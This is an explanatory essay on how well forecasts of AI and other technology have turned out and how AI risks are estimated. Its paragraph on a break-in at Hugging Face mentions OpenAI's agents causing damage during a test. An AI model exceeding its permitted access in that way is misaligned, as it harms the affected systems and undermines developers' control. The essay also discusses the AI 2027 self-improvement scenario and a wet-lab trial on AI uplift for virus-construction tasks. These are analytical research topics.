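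Surveys don't need a comparison group, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in 2025. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier results in mind. Repeating the survey in 2027 would show what people believe then, which may differ from the actual effect.

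### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers have also compared forecasts with results on whether language models might help untrained people acquire the skills to make a virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models would also help novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

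Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts were too high for both groups:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
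| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Measured** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do even without a language model. They expected the models to add about 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' estimate of 8. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

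The forecast of 27% was clearly too high. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the three tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. But 5 of the 76 people without them also succeeded, and these numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, so they also overestimated how many people would succeed. With so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped, as the forecasters predicted, but by much less than they expected.

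Models with high benchmark scores gave the novices little practical help, partly because the novices had to ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results, and rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with language models and 5% without. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in success would roughly double the risk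 of an outbreak. That seems reasonable, since outbreaks also depend on motive, materials and accidents in professional laboratories. But the actual trial measured only what novices can do in a laboratory that someone else has equipped, so it can't test how much greater skill would raise the risk of an outbreak.

Trials like this are also too slow to inform most releases. One of the researchers writes in a METR (2026) post that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Preparing and running the biology trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. That works if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published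 the weights.

### More code than software

Even a correct estimate of how much AI helps with one task doesn't show how much more finished work people will produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but saved only 2.8 times as many sets of changes (commits) and published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for others to use).

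A forecaster who assumed that releases would rise in proportion to commits would have predicted an increase of 180%, but the actual increase was 30%. The number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but the total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace.

The likely reason is that people still have to review code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights and a single stage, shows what follows. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human work, both equal to 1 at the start. Output is then

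(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if *A* grows without limit, output rises by no more than 26%. More capable AI could take over the review as well, and then *H* would no longer limit output.

The study was observational, so the developers who adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways that matching didn't remove. Demirer and colleagues also couldn't observe software that companies keep for internal use. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between code and releases.

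### Slow diffusion or fast self-improvement

Bottlenecks like these are part of why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, with the largest effects unfolding over decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between new methods, the products built on them, early adoption, and the later stage when people adapt their work and institutions to the technology. Language models are a method, for example, and an AI code editor is a product, so a test of the model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

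Narayanan and Kapoor support this with past cases. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road testing had to be safe enough before a larger one could begin. They also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

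AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. In a study the paper cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This is good evidence that individuals can bypass institutions, though a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

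AI Futures Project's more important argument is that AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can apply it to their own research straight away. The group expects this to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, leading to systems that could overcome most other bottlenecks, including regulation. It also rejects the comparison with self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group argues that the cars' long development shows only that current AI needs far more data than people do, which could change.

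Much of the evidence people cite in this debate fits both views. Both sides accept that individuals took up chatbots quickly, and both expect AI to take over AI research gradually, although AI Futures Project thinks that gradual growth can still be extremely fast. A large jump in capability inside AI companies would be a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so they predict that hospitals, courts and other high-stakes institutions would still change slowly after such a jump. AI Futures Project predicts that the old bottlenecks would soon stop mattering. If no jump has happened by the mid-2030s, AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the timing, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about what would follow a jump will remain untested.

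The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The gap between code and releases favours Narayanan and Kapoor, especially because programmers adopt new tools early and face few safety rules. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI's contribution. That is closer to what AI Futures Project expects, but it is also compatible with the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

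The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for them to explain. They think that risks arise mainly from deployment, and so that slow adoption gives society time to adjust. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, when no outside customer had adopted them. One incident doesn't refute a claim about where most risks arise, but this one shows that slow adoption offers little protection against harm that begins inside a developer's own systems.

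### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasting AI's effects differs from forecasting the weather because developers, governments and criminals may react to the forecast. Researchers call a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts a performative prediction. For example, a published warning that a model will help fraudsters may lead banks to check more payments. If fraud then stays rare, the warning will look wrong even if it prevented the fraud.

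Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a serious incident if nobody takes precautions. A forecaster publishes a probability *p*, and people respond by taking precautions that lower the real probability to 0.2 − 0.5*p*. Publishing 20% lowers the real probability to 10%, so the forecast is too high. The only accurate forecast is the one that equals the probability it produces:

*p* = 0.2 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 13%.

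A forecaster who wanted to be well calibrated would publish 13%, even though publishing 20% would make people safer. Publishing 20% would also give a better expected Brier score, 0.10 against about 0.12, because the warning makes incidents rarer and rarer events are easier to score well on.

Sometimes no single forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose a regulator takes no action if the forecast is below 10%, but otherwise requires safeguards that cut the risk from 20% to 2%. Any forecast below 10% leaves the risk at 20%, and any forecast of 10% or more reduces it to 2%. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two forecasts, 20% without the safeguards and 2% with them. This is also more useful to the regulator, who wants to know what the safeguards would do.

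### Conditional and causal forecasts

Forecasts that begin with "if" can still mislead when a conditional forecast is read as a causal one. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome when some condition holds, while a causal forecast gives the probability if someone brings the condition about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with an American election. An already weak economy may help the Democrats win and then stay weak after the election. Someone could therefore correctly predict that the economy is more likely to be weak if the Democrats win, even if their winning does it no harm.

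The same thing can happen with a model release. Suppose half of all new models are sound, with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident after release, and half are flawed, with a 21% chance. The developer's tests are imperfect, so it releases 90% of the sound models and 10% of the flawed ones. Nine in ten released models are then sound, and the chance of an incident given release is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21%, or 3%. If the developer released every model, the chance would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21%, or 11%.

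Suppose an outsider predicts that the next model will carry a 3% risk if the developer releases it. This is a good conditional forecast, but the risk is low because the developer usually holds flawed models back. If the developer skipped the tests because of this forecast, the risk would be 11%.

Markets and tournaments can score conditional forecasts by cancelling the question if the condition isn't met. This method doesn't work for causal forecasts, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the same model hadn't been released. Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing groups. METR could randomise by programming task, and a developer could give a new model to a random half of its users. But this would miss effects that reach everyone, such as a wave of fraud or a change in the law.

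A forecaster can also try to build a causal forecast from conditional ones. In the example above, the forecaster would estimate the risk separately for sound and flawed models, then weight each estimate by how common that kind of model is among all models, not just released ones. The result is correct only if the forecaster has included everything that affects both the release and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could handle them cheaply. At least one company is trying something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

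The institute plans to test causal forecasting in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which they can't do with history. For example, they could test whether making an alliance helps a player win. In ordinary games, allied players might win less often than others because weak players are keener to find allies. Researchers could measure the effect of the alliance itself by replaying the same saved game 200 times with it and 200 times without it. They could then score an AI's causal forecast against that result and see whether the AI had just predicted how often allied players win.

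Astral Codex Ten says that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but that there is no obvious reason why the gap in accuracy between ordinary and causal forecasts should be different in the real world. It might differ because the game's rules are fixed and its players never read the forecasts, while a government that reads a forecast about a new model may change the rules before the developer releases the model.

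## How forecasts of technology and AI have turned out

Researchers have graded several large collections of past technology forecasts. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating reached the second-highest grade, which was for good predictions that had come true.

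*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) found that about 45% of the forecasts were correct. The widespread use of computers in business was among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

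Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and apparently gave some of them up to an 83% chance, so they must have thought the first 100 were more likely still. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

### Why the hit rates disagree

Other studies have found success rates from 14% to more than 76%. One of the largest was a 2012 project for the US Department of Defense, led by Carie Mullins. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess.

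*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

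Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion about long-range forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including one adventure novel, and ten senior US Army scientists graded them. In a later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76% or better, depending on how accuracy is defined.

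| Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | Good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Event close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 or more years ahead | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti, military technology | Technology available by the deadline | 76% or better |

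Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers defined success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013, so it failed if the technology arrived in 2004. Kott and Perconti would have counted that forecast as a success, because they asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline. A system qualified if it had passed its tests or was on sale anywhere in the world, and graders could give partial credit.

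Predicting whether something will happen is also a different skill from predicting when. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods predicted timing best. A test that doesn't count early arrival as an error therefore suits expert forecasts better than one that checks the year.

Who grades the forecasts also matters. Hinesight reports that its futurist author and his colleagues judged about 67% of their own forecasts correct, and that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. Albright's independent experts gave Kahn and Wiener's forecasts much lower marks. But the forecasts were different, so the gap doesn't show how much people overrate their own.

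These rates mean little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a large study of how accurate varied forecasts tend to be when made at least ten years ahead, and found none without serious problems. Many forecasts were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their forecasts with. He was not convinced by the random guesses that Mullins and Fye and colleagues used for comparison.

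In a small 1981 study, researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. As a rough comparison, someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

Forecasts of a technology's effects have been less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found this in predictions Americans made during those years. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy.

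### Surveys of AI researchers

Early predictions about AI were often too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'.

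More systematic surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They were most wrong about the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

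Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers. By the time Alexander graded it, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. That none was late means little, because every median forecast was for 2024 or later. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had happened before the survey. An AI had beaten poker champions in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

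Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. If they had done only this, their predicted dates would have been six years later in the second survey than in the first. The median change was three years, halfway between that and keeping the same dates. This habit could make a forecast look excellent in 2016 and terrible in 2022 without any change in skill.

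The wording of a question also had a large effect. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2138. Forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for the question about tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

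### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the human extinction estimates discussed earlier, compared superforecasters with subject experts. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

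Both groups had greatly underestimated AI. The following table, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
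| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected more progress, but the same tendency made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology in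 their own fields.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, and a continuation of the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have slightly beaten the persistence forecast, but not the trend forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the two simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

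### Forecasts since 2025

Some later forecasts were better. In a survey analysed by Epoch AI, 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, made forecasts about 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was a score of 40% by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on open-ended machine learning problems, but they underestimated performance on hacking exercises, predicting 62% when the best model reached 82%.

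The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (the latest rate of income extended over a year) of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They underestimated it even though they were unusually bullish about AI, with half of them expecting machines that could do every task better than people by 2030. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

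The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, called LEAP, also made forecasts that soon proved too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

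Todd is also one of the forecasters he grades. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for a competitive programming test, 23% by the end of 2026, was also far too low, since the best score was 53% by the end of 2025. He counts his other three forecasts as within the ranges he gave.

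Todd published that count in October 2026, before two of the three forecasts came due at the end of the year. One of those two, $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies, may prove too high. He also had a reason to favor the finding that almost everyone was too cautious, because critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he publishes his own misses, and the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI also found underestimates.

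Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This is a major success, because someone who knew only the test scores of 2026 might well have expected large effects. These forecasters underestimated capability but were about right on the economy as a whole, which is the opposite of the pattern Wise found. They may have been partly lucky, since they might have done worse on GDP if they had known the true scores in advance.

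Mathematics produced the most surprising results. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. These are seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Independent mathematicians had not verified the solution when Todd wrote, and he notes that this could take several years. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

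### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Many readers thought its pace was absurdly fast. Todd reports that AI Futures Project later compared the story with events and found that actual progress had been 70 to 90% as fast. At that rate, 17 months of actual progress would match about 12 to 15 months in the story.

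This makes the story more accurate than most forecasts of the period, though still somewhat too fast. But it was too slow on one important measure, revenue. In the story, the largest AI company earns an annualised $38 billion by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

The group that wrote the story also graded it. The grade covers only the early months, when events could match the story simply because existing trends continued. Good marks for predicting 2026 are weak evidence about the later jump to superintelligence, which is the most disputed part. The story describes what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. Readers who treat the story as the group's central estimate will therefore judge the group too harshly when progress is slower.

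### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists a decade later. Software became good at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to perform and take responsibility for the result. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

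Todd thinks company leaders have been only a little too optimistic recently. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. That error is small for someone wondering whether AI will transform society in this decade or the next, but a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three could be a serious problem for a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train. Company leaders also gain from optimistic forecasts, which attract investors and staff.

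Whether people remember a forecast depends a lot on how it turned out. Muehlhauser notes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient, while doubters list embarrassing failures. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But if 500 well-known people each make a bold prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about ten will be right, and anyone who hasn't seen the other 490 predictions will think those ten people are visionaries.

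Underestimates of AI progress also tend to show up sooner than overestimates. If AI is forecast to first do a task in 2054 and does it earlier, the forecast is known to be too slow as soon as that happens. If AI is going to take until 2080, nobody will know that the forecast was too fast until 2054. Any 2026 count of errors in AI forecasts therefore includes many of the underestimates but leaves out overestimates with distant deadlines. Forecasts of a quantity on a fixed date, such as revenue at the end of 2025, avoid this problem, and those were too low as well.

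### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests people and AI systems on the same kinds of questions, some about economic and other data series and others from prediction markets. In July, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had already caught up on data questions in May, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

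The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate their performance. When people still led the ranking, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued that most of the questions settled by then favoured AI because they were short-term and rich in data.

Another doubt is that AI systems may do well on the market questions by staying close to the market's current price, which they can see and which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* analysed 423,396 forecasts on such questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. A system that copies the market could match a good forecaster's score without being able to forecast anything that has no market.

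Tournament results also suggest that the best AI systems are competitive. Telling the Future (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer tournament on Metaculus. The forecaster who writes it works with one of the companies that build these systems. He says AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, but that it is sometimes overconfident or makes mistakes with probabilities.

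AI systems that are skilled at forecasting general questions are not yet good at forecasting AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster then gives higher numbers for every question about AI without really working out what fast progress would imply.

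Even before the latest surprises, some evidence suggested that forecasters did worse on AI than on other topics. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies on both the AI questions and the rest, but the improvement was only about 70% as large on the AI questions. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

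### Competing explanations of the underestimates

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the missed forecasts may not need a special explanation, since even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes wrong. Most AI abilities also improve together, so unexpectedly fast progress in AI overall could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. On this view, counting each miss as a separate failure exaggerates the problem.

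Correlation between outcomes greatly affects how surprising the tournament's results were. If the four AI outcomes in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would have been 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities, making the result unlucky rather than almost impossible. For the experts, the same calculation gives 0.2% and 8.6%, so with the closest possible link their result would not even have been very unlucky.

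But a single piece of bad luck should not affect forecasts that people made after seeing it. Tournament participants made their forecasts in 2022, Todd and others on the expert panel made theirs in 2025, and in 2026 forecasters put the chance of a Millennium Prize result at 5%. Each group knew about most of the earlier progress and could have adjusted for it. Progress may have sped up unexpectedly each time, but chance becomes a less plausible explanation the more often this happens. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasters overestimate the time to an event about as often as they underestimate it, so they don't generally expect progress to be too slow.

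A second explanation is that forecasters gave too much weight to slow rates of change in the past. Todd says he did this. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after three more steps. Someone who expects it to rise by two points each time will predict 10%.

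This explanation has the best evidence. The revenue forecasts for 2025 contained the same mistake, since many forecasters assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year. It grew about 4.8 times, so even a forecaster who started from an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion and tripled it would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters got the hacking exercises wrong because they didn't extend the existing trend. In the 2022 tournament, extending trends beat individual forecasters, though that result covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI.

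Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that the usual forecasting advice is wrong for AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, and people who reason from one big idea normally do worse. In AI, the big idea that more computing power keeps producing more capable models may have been a better guide than any base rate.

The record gives some support to the idea that understanding the causes of progress improves forecasts. *AI 2027* started from a theory about AI speeding up its own research and was closer than most forecasts. Todd argued in 2025 that four drivers of progress, including larger training runs and more computing time per answer, would all keep working, and so far they have. But his numbers were still too low because he underestimated how fast these drivers would work. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no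 more accurate than those who expected it later. Experts on climate technology also knew of strong reasons to expect progress, but relying on them made their forecasts less accurate.

Big ideas also look better in hindsight. Hinton's forecast about radiology and Simon's 1965 forecast about AI both rested on big ideas, and both were wrong. A fair test would require forecasters to name the driving cause beforehand, derive numbers from it and compare their errors with those of a simple trend. Nobody seems to have done this for AI on a large scale. Until someone does, slow anchoring better explains most of the misses, because it doesn't assume that anyone can reliably pick the right big idea.

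### Revising a forecast before the news arrives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if people can predict which way a new model will change their minds, they should change them now. Many people became much more worried about AI after using GPT-4, although they could have predicted that models would keep improving. The argument also applies to forecasters who have underestimated the pace of progress several times, whatever the cause.

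Under the rules of probability, a person's current probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance and is 60% sure of raising this to at least 40% next year. Even if the figure fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least 24%, so 20% is too low today. In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold should have been at least 95% sure that they would not raise their estimate to 50% or higher before the question was settled.

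A forecaster can still think their estimate will probably rise slightly. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of passing a certain test by 2030 if investment continues and no chance if it collapses, and investment is 80% likely to continue. The overall chance is 40%. The estimate will probably rise to 50% as investment continues, but it may fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out, so the average revision is zero, which is all Carlsmith's rule requires.

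Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore suggest a mistake but don't prove one, since each could have been a response to surprising new evidence. The 13-year change in researchers' median date would have been a mistake if they could have predicted it. A forecaster can check for this by recording, along with each probability, what they expect it to be in six months, and then comparing that expectation with their actual probability six months later.

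It is harder to know how large a correction to make. A forecaster who moves every date earlier because the last few were too late will predict dates that are too early if progress slows. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since, but he had less than a year of results to judge them by when he wrote this.

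## What past accuracy says about rare catastrophes

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants made forecasts that could be checked within a few years and also estimated the chance that humanity would die out by 2100. Those who did best on the short-term questions did not agree about extinction. If they had, that would have been a reason to give their view more weight.

### How far apart the estimates are

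The participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 varied widely both within and between groups:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the experts' 75th percentile estimate for AI is at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th percentile estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general.

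*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most participants kept their views because they looked for evidence that confirmed them, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon embarrass them. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more practical reasons. One said they often waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then. Another doubted that written comments were suitable for such complex arguments.

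The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of respondents. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One of its staff thought the wording would affect tournament participants less, since many had already considered the subject, but nobody knew how much less.

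Newer estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction.

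### Whether accurate forecasters see more or less risk

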